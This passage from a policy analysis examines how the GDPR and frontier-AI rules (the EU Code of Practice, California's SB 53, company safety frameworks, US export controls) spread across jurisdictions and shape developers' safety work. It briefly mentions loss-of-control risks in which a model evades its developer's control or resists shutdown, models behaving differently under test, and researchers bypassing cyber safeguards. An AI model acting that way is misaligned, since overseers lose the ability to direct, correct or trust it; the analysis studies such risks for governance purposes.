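Websites were more likely to keep large suppliers than small ones. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration among suppliers rose by 17% in the first week, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share, and returned to its earlier level by the end of the year, except in advertising. Peukert and colleagues, who studied far more sites across the whole world, found a rise of only 1.7%, which they also traced to Google. A large supplier may seem safer to a website that shares liability for its suppliers'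 mistakes.

A fall in the number of trackers is harder to interpret when tracking is concentrated in a few companies. Suppose someone visits ten websites, each of which uses Google and four smaller companies. If every site drops two of the smaller ones, the number of connections falls from 50 to 30, or by 40%, but Google still sees all ten visits. Whether this person has more privacy depends on whether the number of companies collecting data matters more than how much any one of them collects.

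The largest estimate of the law's cost comes from Janßen and colleagues, who studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47%. Apps also became less intrusive, though partly because of an earlier trend. Using a model of demand, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. This estimate excludes the value they got from the extra privacy.

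Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, objected that the study had no control group and probably overestimated how many apps left because of the GDPR. They thought other developments in the Play Store might explain the departures better. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. The survey covered only developers who were still in business. It shows that some of the effect is real, but not that the GDPR removed a third of the store's apps.

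### The case for the GDPR

Most of these studies collected their data soon after the law took effect. Peukert and colleagues stopped in November 2018, and Johnson and colleagues at the end of that year. Frankenreiter stopped in October 2019, as did Janßen and colleagues. All four therefore missed the first penalties for websites' cookie practices. In December 2020 the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million, and in January 2022 it fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million. By April 2022, European authorities had imposed 1,054 fines totaling more than €1.6 billion for all kinds of GDPR violations. By contrast, the largest settlement so far under California's privacy law, with Disney, was $2.75 million, according to a state announcement cited in *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of web tracking.

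The rights also have value that a count of trackers does not measure. People can now demand that a company delete their records, and can complain to a public authority if it refuses. Few people may ever do so, but the possibility gives companies a reason to know what data they hold.

More recent measurements suggest that the law reduces tracking. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* (April 2026) reports a comparison of ten jurisdictions. On 525 websites popular around the world, users in EU countries encountered 50.5% fewer tracker connections than users elsewhere. The average was 4.2 per site in Germany and 5.3 in Spain, against 11.7 in California and 11.2 in Australia. On 36 of these sites, the researchers also compared ignoring the cookie banner with clicking "accept". Ignoring it led to 48.5% fewer tracker connections in Germany and 21.1% fewer in California.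 An opt-in rule seems to protect people who do nothing, although about half of the connections in Germany were still made.

A comparison between countries at one point in time can't separate the GDPR's effect from other differences, such as the local advertising market or older cookie rules. The article attributes much of the variation to enforcement, which is plausible given the rebound in 2018, but ten jurisdictions are too few to establish it. The comparison did use the same 525 websites, so the difference isn't simply due to Europeans visiting other sites.

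The figures that suggest the GDPR works in Europe also weaken the case that companies have extended its benefits abroad. If Europeans encounter half as many trackers on the same websites, the owners of those websites are telling visitors apart and tracking everyone else about twice as heavily.

### From adoption to harm

None of these studies measured the harms that privacy laws exist to prevent, such as fraud with stolen data, unwanted exposure and manipulation. Researchers counted tracker connections, suppliers and rights in policies because they could observe them. A proxy like these can improve while the risk stays the same or changes form, as the concentration of suppliers shows. Gilman and Wagman (2024) reviewed the economic research and found growing evidence of the costs of privacy rules and only slight evidence of their benefits. They added that researchers had studied the benefits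 too little, so the gap may partly reflect which effects are easier to measure.

The parts of the GDPR that spread fastest, new policy text and consent banners, were also the easiest to see and the cheapest to adopt. An outside observer could learn very little from them about what happened to anyone's data. In Frankenreiter's sample, a site could rewrite most of its policy without giving Americans any new rights. Wide adoption of a rule's visible requirements is therefore weak evidence of less harm, unless someone has also checked that companies changed their conduct and that the change reduces the harm in question. The same caution applies to counting how many AI developers publish a safety framework.

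## How far frontier-model rules have spread

Users in Chicago and Munich who open the same chatbot usually get answers from the same trained model, but they may see different features, and a different legal entity may be responsible for the service in each place. A developer that finds a new danger in the model may have to inform the authorities in one place but not the other. As with the GDPR, some parts of a rule can affect people abroad while others apply only in the jurisdiction that adopted it, so it helps to look at each layer of the product separately.

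### What a developer can vary by country

A developer can cheaply copy a model's weights to a data centre in another country, but making a different version requires more training, as Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out. The developer also has to protect a second set of weights from theft and run a second round of tests, because further training can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

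Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, written when the Act was still a proposal, concluded that companies could keep separate coding processes for different markets more easily than separate conveyor belts. LinkedIn would probably change its system worldwide because its users form one network, while tools that screen job applicants using local data could differ by country. A frontier model is also software, but its training run is more like a conveyor belt because it is harder to duplicate for each market.

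Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and every copy of the weights includes those refusals. Filters outside the model are easier to vary. Anthropic already makes exceptions for security specialists, who can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for access to legitimate uses that its safeguards would otherwise restrict. A company that can vary its filters for a verified customer can presumably vary them for a country. If it publishes the weights, it loses this control, because anyone can then run the model without the filters.

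The remaining layers are much easier to vary by jurisdiction. Writing a second safety framework mostly takes staff time, each report already goes to a particular regulator, and developers need only location checks to delay a release or a feature in one region.

### One framework for several laws

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single public document that serves as both the framework required by California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework required by the Code. It applies to models that meet either law's definition, so the EU's lower compute threshold largely sets its scope.

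The contents come from both European and American rules. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's specified risks, but no American state law lists it. The casualty and damage thresholds match California's. OpenAI also covers some internal use of its models because a model might get around oversight, which matches a Californian duty. EU law is less clear about models that stay inside the company, although Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned developers not to assume that the AI Act excludes them.

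OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added enough protection. This commitment is the Code's main addition to the state laws. Most surprisingly, OpenAI did not limit it to Europe, even though doing so would probably have cost less. California could therefore in principle enforce it where catastrophic risk is at stake. However, OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable, and it can amend the document as long as it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days.

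Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI promises to reassess a model and update its report if the grounds for accepting the model's risk weaken materially, but only for models subject to the AI Act. This limit depends on the model rather than the customer, so if OpenAI sells the same model in Germany and Brazil, a new assessment for the AI Office also covers the weights that Brazilians use. Legal responsibility still differs by region, with OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the Code in the EU.

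In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework as its compliance document for that law "and other regulatory requirements". In the announcement, Anthropic listed the risks of cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, its description of the framework also included harmful manipulation, the only risk specified in the Code that the earlier list had omitted. The Code is the most likely reason for the addition.

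Both companies also kept an older, voluntary policy. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. Each company therefore separates what the law requires from what it chooses to do, rather than having separate documents for Europe and America. The voluntary policy can go further than the law, but it is easier to weaken than the legally required document.

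### Where the shared duties came from

CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI and found four duties in all of them: developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. Only three of the nine are enacted state laws, those of California, New York and Illinois. The others are the Code, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (SB 1047), the voluntary commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic.

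CSIS doubted that the Brussels effect explained why the frameworks agree. They developed side by side between 2023 and 2025, and many of the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the European group on transparency and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The same few companies gave their views to regulators in each jurisdiction. The compute threshold in the state laws also has an American source, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

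CSIS also cited a 2025 Oxford study that found close alignment between the Code and the companies' own frameworks. The companies may have followed the Code, or its drafters may have started from what companies already did. The second explanation fits the dates better for Anthropic, which published its first policy almost two years before the final Code.

Copying is easier to see among the American states. CSIS described a "lock-in effect" in which the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards the final, less controversial version of California's SB 53 once it existed. An earlier version of New York's bill was stricter on release than California's law because it would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models, but the final act has no such ban. The version that spread was therefore the one that had been able to pass, and it was milder than New York's legislators had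 first proposed. Illinois used the same template but kept the independent audit. Virginia and Connecticut instead passed laws on independent organisations that verify AI systems.

### Signatories and holdouts

A company has reasons to sign the Code that are unrelated to its conduct outside the EU. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines, benefits that apply only in the EU.

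In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, on safety and security, transparency, and copyright. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) had reported about 26 initial signatories in August 2025, and all the large American developers among them were still listed. The total matters little because the safety chapter concerns only companies with the most advanced models, and most of the 21 probably have none.

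xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. People sometimes cite this as a partial refusal. For the prevention of catastrophes it is hardly a refusal at all, since the chapter xAI signed is the one that covers systemic risk.

Meta was still not on the list in September 2026, so it has not accepted the Code's detailed procedures, although the AI Act applies to it. The major Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list either. They must obey the Act for models they offer in the EU, but a company that earns most of its money in China has little reason to follow European practice at home, much as American carmakers had little reason to follow the EU's directive on vehicle materials. This is a large gap in any worldwide default, because people in many countries can download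 Chinese models and run them on their own computers.

Two analyses of company documents suggest opposite conclusions about whether the AI Act has influenced companies outside the EU, and neither is very informative about frontier models. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers still used the GDPR's vocabulary in their privacy policies, but only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act. However, privacy policies are unlikely to describe safety measures such as those against biological weapons. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article, cited an analysis of almost 3,000 companies in which nearly half of those that mentioned the Act were headquartered outside the EU. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a mention may mean only that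 they comply there.

### Late and missing releases in Europe

Figueiredo (2026) reported that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examined 375 language models and found that 11% reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% in the UK. Companies can offer different models in different places, although most models reached Europe without delay.

Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, attributed the 11% to data protection rules. Figueiredo reported a narrower finding, that the GDPR accounted for most of the delays that regulation caused. The British figure fits this, because the UK kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases, though they warned that enforcement, still to come when the study appeared, could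 change this.

Delays may also be getting rarer. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no publicly released model that was late or missing in either place between January and May 2026. The researchers suggested that developers now had more experienced compliance staff and more to gain from selling widely, and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

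During the same months, companies limited some models to selected organisations. Anthropic did this in April with Claude Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, Anthropic chose not to release the model publicly because of these capabilities, and no authority could have forced it to withhold the model. The restriction was not limited to Europe. Withholding such a model only from Europe would do little to protect Europeans, since an attacker elsewhere could use it against European computers.

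The simple cost calculation, in which a developer blocks Europe for three months and sells everywhere else, leaves this out. It may still describe how a company would handle a risk that stays local, such as manipulation in one country's election.

### Few copies abroad

Other governments have shown less interest in the AI Act than they did in the GDPR. In a survey that appears to date from 2025, CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that Peru had laws modelled on the Act, while similar bills in Canada and Brazil had stalled. The UK, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches. Norway was adopting the Act itself because of its close legal ties to the EU, not as an independent choice.

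South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but applies it very differently. Developers of "high-impact" systems mostly assess themselves, and outside certification is optional. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU's fines for the most serious breaches can reach 7% of worldwide turnover, or €3.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in sales. The Korean law also requires developers of models above a compute threshold to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, so it is closer to frontier rules elsewhere than CEPA's comparison suggests.

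Neither Japan nor China has copied the Code. Japan relies on voluntary cooperation, and its 2025 AI law sets no penalties for developers. China regulated generative AI before the EU did, with rules that took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the Chinese public, and much of their text concerns the content those services may generate.

CEPA collected several explanations for why governments have hesitated to copy the EU's AI Act. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin considered the Act too complex to copy easily, because it combines product safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law. Marco Almada and Anca Radu of the University of Luxembourg argued that the EU had moved ahead of international negotiations. High costs before a product reaches the market also put governments off. These objections mostly concern the whole Act, including its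 rules on medical devices and hiring software. A government could reject most of the Act and still copy the much shorter part on frontier models.

The EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the US midterm elections in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It is working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes to find a more receptive Congress.

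### Resistance from Washington

The Trump administration opposed state AI laws as well as European ones. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would override the states' rules.

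Neither measure stopped the spread of California's model. SB 53 took effect on schedule, and New York and Illinois completed their own versions during 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) noted that federal AI policy was moving towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted the March recommendations, though a bipartisan discussion draft from June combined a three-year override with duties similar to the states'.

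The administration has since obtained promises from companies instead. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint commitment covering independent audits and internal controls. Meta had earlier declined voluntary safety commitments from Brussels. Companies could undergo independent audits before Illinois requires them in 2028, but no law compels the signatories to keep the commitment.

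The US government also restricted access to American models directly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied to foreign persons everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to public reporting, the letter followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.

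The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, even though the rule was about foreigners. Companies can usually tell which country a customer is in, but they can't distinguish a Canadian working in Texas from a Texan. They can easily vary access only when the rule depends on something they can already check, or when they have time to build a new check.

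On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce".

After the controls ended, it remained unclear whether they had been legal. The Commerce Department had treated remote use of a model as an export, although in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. If the government can impose such controls again, it can withdraw a model from Europe overnight, whatever European law requires. GovAI suggested that American national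 security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

### Which layers the strictest rule governs

| Layer | Same worldwide? | What mainly determines it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained weights and built-in refusals** | Usually | The cost of training and testing a second version; no law prescribes the weights |
| **Outside filters** | Not necessarily | Company policy, which can differ by customer |
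| **Safety framework** | Yes at OpenAI and Anthropic | The Code and SB 53 together |
| **Risk assessment before release** | Largely, for models also sold in the EU | The Code, for its signatories |
| **Reports to regulators** | No | Each jurisdiction's own law |
| **Release date and features** | Usually, with exceptions | Commercial plans, the GDPR and US security policy |

The strictest rules have spread furthest in the safety framework and the risk assessment behind it. Even there, the worldwide default combines European and Californian requirements and covers only the companies that signed the Code. OpenAI's commitment on release could extend the Code's strictest provision to every market, but there is no public case of a signatory withholding a model worldwide because the Code required it.

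Model weights matter most to users, and they would be nearly the same everywhere even without these laws. The laws improve the weights only if an assessment leads a developer to change them, and outsiders can rarely tell whether that has happened.

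## How a list of named risks directs safety work

A safety assessment can only improve a model if it covers the right dangers, and the law strongly influences which dangers a developer looks for. The Code and the state laws each contain a short list of named risks. The lists are similar, but differences in wording affect what a safety team has to test.

### What each law names

Under the state laws, a risk counts as catastrophic only if the model would contribute to the harm in one of a few listed ways. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises these as expert-level help with weapons; crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human intervention; and escape from control. The Code specifies four risks, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines them at greater length.

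| Risk | The Code | The state laws |
|---|---|---|
| **CBRN** | Enabling "attacks or accidents", with materials as well as weapons | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon |
| **Cyber offence** | Enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", whoever carries them out | A cyberattack by the model without meaningful human involvement |
| **Loss of control** | Humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
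| **Other crimes by the model** | Not listed separately | Acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human involvement |
| **Harmful manipulation** | "Strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers | Not listed |

The largest practical difference is in cyber offence. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find flaws in hospital software, picks its targets and shuts down 40 hospitals, killing 60 patients. The Code covers this because the model enabled the attack. The state definition may not, because people directed the attack throughout. A developer that tested only for the state laws could focus on what its model does on its own and spend less time on how much it helps a skilled human attacker.

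OpenAI dealt with the mismatch by merging the lists. Its definition of loss of control combines California's four crimes with the Code's language about directing and shutting down a model.

### The open search and the four fixed risks

Signatories of the Code must look beyond the four specified risks. Measure 2.1 has two parts, and a company must complete both before releasing a model.

One part is an open search, in which the company lists risks that its model might pose in any area the EU's definition covers, from public health to society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental harm and concentration of power. The company must also consider past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific advisers.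 It then decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

To decide whether a risk is systemic, the company applies the Code's three conditions (advanced capabilities, impact on the EU market and spread at scale). Six other characteristics strengthen the case, such as harm that happens quickly or is hard to reverse.

The other part of Measure 2.1 requires no such judgement. The company must treat all four specified risks as systemic, whatever its search finds.

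Suppose a developer's search turns up reports that some users become emotionally dependent on its chatbot. Public mental health is among the Code's examples, so the risk goes on the initial list. The developer then asks whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. If older and weaker chatbots cause the same dependence, it can answer no, describe its search in the report to the AI Office, and stop there. If it answers yes, it must write scenarios of how the harm could occur, run state-of-the-art tests, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must always take these four steps for the specified risks.

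The last step also depends on whether the risk is a specified one. For a specified risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if such tiers are unsuitable.

The requirement that a risk affect the EU market matters if companies use the Code as their worldwide default. Read strictly, it limits a company's search for unlisted risks to dangers to Europe. If a model's safeguards worked badly in Hausa, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, the people at risk would be mostly outside the EU, and the company could reasonably leave the problem out of its search.

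### How the list shrank

The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, named six risks. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists them as cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) named five, because the drafters merged automated research into a category called loss of human oversight.

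The second draft also explained how the drafters had chosen which risks to name. They considered whether major international reports recognised a risk and whether a developer could assess it by studying the model. They also considered "established practice", meaning that developers, scientists or others had already shown how to assess at least part of it. These are sensible criteria for a rule that companies must follow straight away, but they favour risks for which someone has already built a test.

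Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) cut the list to four risks in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They moved discrimination to a second list, of risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, freedom of expression and sexual abuse material. They described some of the risks left off the main list as serious but better addressed by other laws, including the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the GDPR, and the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets.

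The digital rights group CDT disagreed, and in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) it found gaps in each of those other laws. The platform law requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to the company that builds a product such as a hiring tool, and that company usually cannot change the underlying model. The digital markets law does not require companies to assess risks to fundamental rights.

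CDT also disputed that discrimination has little to do with advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones, yet could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds for today's models, discrimination can meet the Code's test for a systemic risk.

The final Code kept the list at four but strengthened the open search. Signatories must now draw on the Code's examples when they compile their initial list, and the drafters added public mental health and concentration of power to those examples. Among the sources of risk that companies should consider, they added capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights. CDT's complaint that the drafters had removed "all incentives" to assess such risks was too strong even for the third draft, and it fits the final text less well. Companies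 can still face discrimination lawsuits and bad publicity. But discrimination still has no compulsory tiers, and a company can still decide that it isn't a systemic risk.

### Rights in a product-safety law

Before the drafting began, the legal scholars Almada and Radu (2024) warned in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the AI Act would handle this kind of harm badly. They traced the problem to the EU's lack of a general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The EU instead based the Act on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed the method it uses for product safety.

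Product-safety law treats risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity. This works well for a machine that might crush someone's hand, but less well for harms that are hard to quantify or that build up from many small acts. If a model makes each of 10 million job applicants 0.1 percentage points less likely to get an interview because of their background, together they lose 10,000 interviews. Yet no single decision looks like an accident, and most of the applicants will never know they were affected.

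Almada and Radu argued that the EU would export this weakness along with the Act. If companies and the public believe that meeting the EU's standard is enough to protect people's rights, designers will give low priority to whatever the standard leaves out, and nobody will notice the harm until it has happened. A government that copies the Act may also copy the weakness, even though it can legislate on rights directly. They considered this route less likely than the first, and so far few governments have copied the Act.

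The demotion of discrimination fits their argument, although the drafters gave a different reason for it. Abroad, the gap does less harm in countries with strong discrimination and privacy laws, because a company that follows the Code must still obey those laws. The danger is greater where the Code is the only standard the company follows.

The objection is weaker for mass-casualty risks, which suit product-safety law better because they involve identifiable events. Even so, nobody has data on how often humans lose control of advanced models, so a calculated likelihood would be mostly guesswork. The Code allows for this by accepting a qualitative rating such as "moderate" instead of a number.

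### Why a list moves effort

Even a company that wants to prevent every kind of harm has to decide where to put its people. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. In their best-known example, teachers paid according to test results spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss.

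In their model, the worker's time and attention are limited, so an extra hour on one task makes an hour on another more costly. A reward for the measured task therefore draws hours away from the unmeasured one. Let *B*₁ be the value of an extra hour on the measured task, *B*₂ the value of an hour on the unmeasured task, and *d* the number of hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each hour added to the measured one. A reward for the measured task is worthwhile only if

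*B*₁ > *d* × *B*₂.

If the two values are 10 and 15 and *d* is 0.5, the employer gains 10 and loses 7.5, so a reward makes sense. If *d* is 0.8, the employer still gains 10 but loses 12, and would do better to offer no reward, even though the measured task is useful.

With frontier models, the regulator corresponds to the employer and the developer to the worker. The reward is avoiding fines and receiving the lighter scrutiny that signatories expect. Neither is guaranteed, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so signatories have a further reason to do well on whatever the AI Office is likely to examine.

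Consider a hypothetical developer with 100 safety staff and two equally serious risks, A and B. In this example, protection against each risk equals 10 times the square root of the number of people working on it, because the first few people find the most important problems. The developer values both kinds of protection equally and assigns 50 people to each risk.

A new rule then requires checks for risk A but not for risk B. Good results on A now also satisfy the regulator, which doubles the value of protection against A to the company. The best split of staff is the square of that two-to-one ratio, or four people on A for every one on B.

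| | Staff on A | Staff on B | Protection against A | Protection against B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the rule** | 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| **After, with 100 staff** | 80 | 20 | 89.4 | 44.7 | 134.2 |
| **After, with free hiring** | 200 | 50 | 141.4 | 70.7 | 212.1 |

With a fixed staff, increasing the number of people working on A from 50 to 80 raises protection against A by 26% and lowers protection against B by 37%. Overall protection falls by 5% if the two risks are equally serious, but rises by about 11% if A would do three times as much harm as B. A list that names the more serious risk can therefore make people safer even while it draws staff away from other work.

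In the last row, the company can hire as many people as it likes at the same cost per person, so it hires 150 more for A and moves nobody from B. A list therefore crowds out other work only if safety work is limited by something the company can't simply buy. Money is probably not the main limit for the largest developers. They have more trouble finding time before a release and people who can judge whether a model gives real help with a pathogen.

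Some work also protects against several risks at once. Security that stops thieves from copying a model's weights protects against any misuse they had planned, and a method for detecting when a model behaves differently under test improves every other test. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a reward for one task can increase effort on another if the tasks complement each other in this way.

They also suggested giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A developer could have a separate team for unlisted risks, whose staff can't be reassigned when a compliance deadline approaches. Executives would still set that team's budget, but they would have to make any cuts openly.

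Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) made a similar argument about the first draft of the Code, without the economists' model. The company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, warned that work on the listed risks would leave too few resources for dangers with better evidence. It was most worried that companies would cause harm unintentionally by using immature AI in important systems, for example if faulty AI-written code caused a worldwide outage. It also dismissed CBRN risks as remote and loss of control as speculative, but that judgement now carries less weight than the warning about resources, because models have become much more capable since December 2024. Hugging Face also had an interest in the outcome, because it speaks for many small developers who would struggle to run specialised tests.

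### Harmful manipulation as a test

If a list directs effort, a company should do more about a risk once the law names it. Harmful manipulation is a useful case because OpenAI had recently decided to do less about it. Its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and chose to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The Code's latest draft at the time still listed manipulation, as did the final version that July.

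OpenAI's legal framework, published in May 2026, restored manipulation to the list of risks but says much less about it than about the others. The framework sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, with examples of what a model in each tier could do. It has no tiers for manipulation and describes its approach to that risk as "exploratory". OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of the other three risks, but is still at an early stage in working out how to assess manipulation.

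The Code allows a company to omit tiers only for risks outside the specified four, so OpenAI's public summary appears to fall short on manipulation. However, the full framework that the AI Office receives may contain tiers that the summary leaves out.

OpenAI has a serious argument that monitoring after release may protect against influence operations better than testing a model beforehand. Whether an operation succeeds depends on fake accounts, audiences and timing, which a developer can't observe in pre-release tests. Hugging Face had likewise argued that persuasion depends too much on context for anyone to evaluate it meaningfully in the model alone.

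However, the Code already requires monitoring after release for every systemic risk, as well as testing beforehand. The AI Office appears to see the two as working together. In July 2026, it met with the Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the Code, and discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Researchers can also test for part of the Code's definition in advance, by measuring whether a long conversation with a model changes people's beliefs more than a conversation with another person does.

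Other developers responded differently. Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, two months after the final Code. The threshold covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and it shows that a developer can at least write down a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic's compliance framework of December 2025 already had tiers for evaluating capabilities, but Anthropic added manipulation to its published list only later.

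Regulators had not settled the method either. By March 2026 manipulation had been on the final list for eight months, but the taskforce was still discussing how to define realistic test scenarios, such as manipulation through chatbots, apps or widely distributed AI-generated content, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

The list quickly changed what companies wrote, but changed their testing much less evenly. The multitask model would predict roughly this, because companies put effort into work that someone can check, and nobody yet had an agreed way to check work on manipulation. The evidence is limited, since none of these companies publishes how many people work on each risk. OpenAI also wrote its framework before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and might add tiers if the office asks for them.

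The same thing can happen within a listed risk. OpenAI directs its CBRN safeguards mainly at biological and chemical threats and prioritizes biological tests. It explains that biological threats could be more severe, that building a nuclear weapon requires scarce materials, and that nobody can study the subject fully without classified information. The first two are reasons to worry less about nuclear weapons. The third only explains why nuclear risks are hard to test for, and a regulator who sees a completed CBRN assessment could easily miss the difference.

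### Did the companies write the list?

Defenders of the Code can point to its open search for further risks. Oliver and colleagues designed the rules to accommodate such risks because they did not want to lock in "an inappropriately small set". A company that took the search seriously could add a new risk to its list without waiting for anyone to amend the Code.

But the company has little to gain from finding another systemic risk, because each one brings more scenarios, tests and estimates, and one more possible reason to delay a release. If the company decides that a risk isn't systemic, few outsiders are in a position to object. The AI Office can read how the company searched for risks and may question the result. Outside evaluators are less likely to, because their job is to test the model for the risks the company has already identified. CDT noticed this weakness in the third draft.

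OpenAI's published list of the risks it currently addresses contains only the Code's four specified risks. Anthropic's public list covered the same four once the company added manipulation. Perhaps no other risk currently meets the Code's three conditions, or the companies have told the AI Office about risks they don't discuss in public. But if both searches ended with only the risks the companies had to include anyway, the open search has so far had little visible effect. This doesn't establish whether important dangers are missing from every list.

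A stronger reply is that the list came from work the companies were already doing. OpenAI's four categories from 2023 are nearly the same as the Code's final four. The drafters treated established practice as a reason to include a risk, and Hugging Face suspected them of choosing risks that large developers would readily accept. If the developers would have tested for biological weapons and cyberattacks anyway, the laws aren't responsible for those tests or for any work they displaced.

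This is probably right about CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but it does not explain why manipulation is on the list. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. If companies had simply dictated the list, the risk would probably not have reappeared in OpenAI's legal framework a year later. For manipulation, the Code changed at least what OpenAI had to write down and defend to a regulator.

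For the other three risks, the laws mostly make it harder for developers to stop safety work they already do. Anthropic saw this as a benefit, because a developer under pressure from competitors can't quietly abandon its commitments. But the laws also make mistakes harder to correct. In the staffing example, a company that already had 80 people on risk A would move nobody when the rule took effect. The rule would affect it only later, if new evidence showed that A was less dangerous than everyone had thought and the company wanted to move 30 of those people to other work.

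## Chemicals: listed substances, unlisted substitutes and the duty to supply data

Governments have listed banned chemicals for much longer than they have listed AI risks, so there is more evidence of what companies do about a danger the list leaves out. They often replace a banned substance with a close chemical relative that is still legal. If the relative turns out to be about as harmful, specialists call the switch a regrettable substitution.

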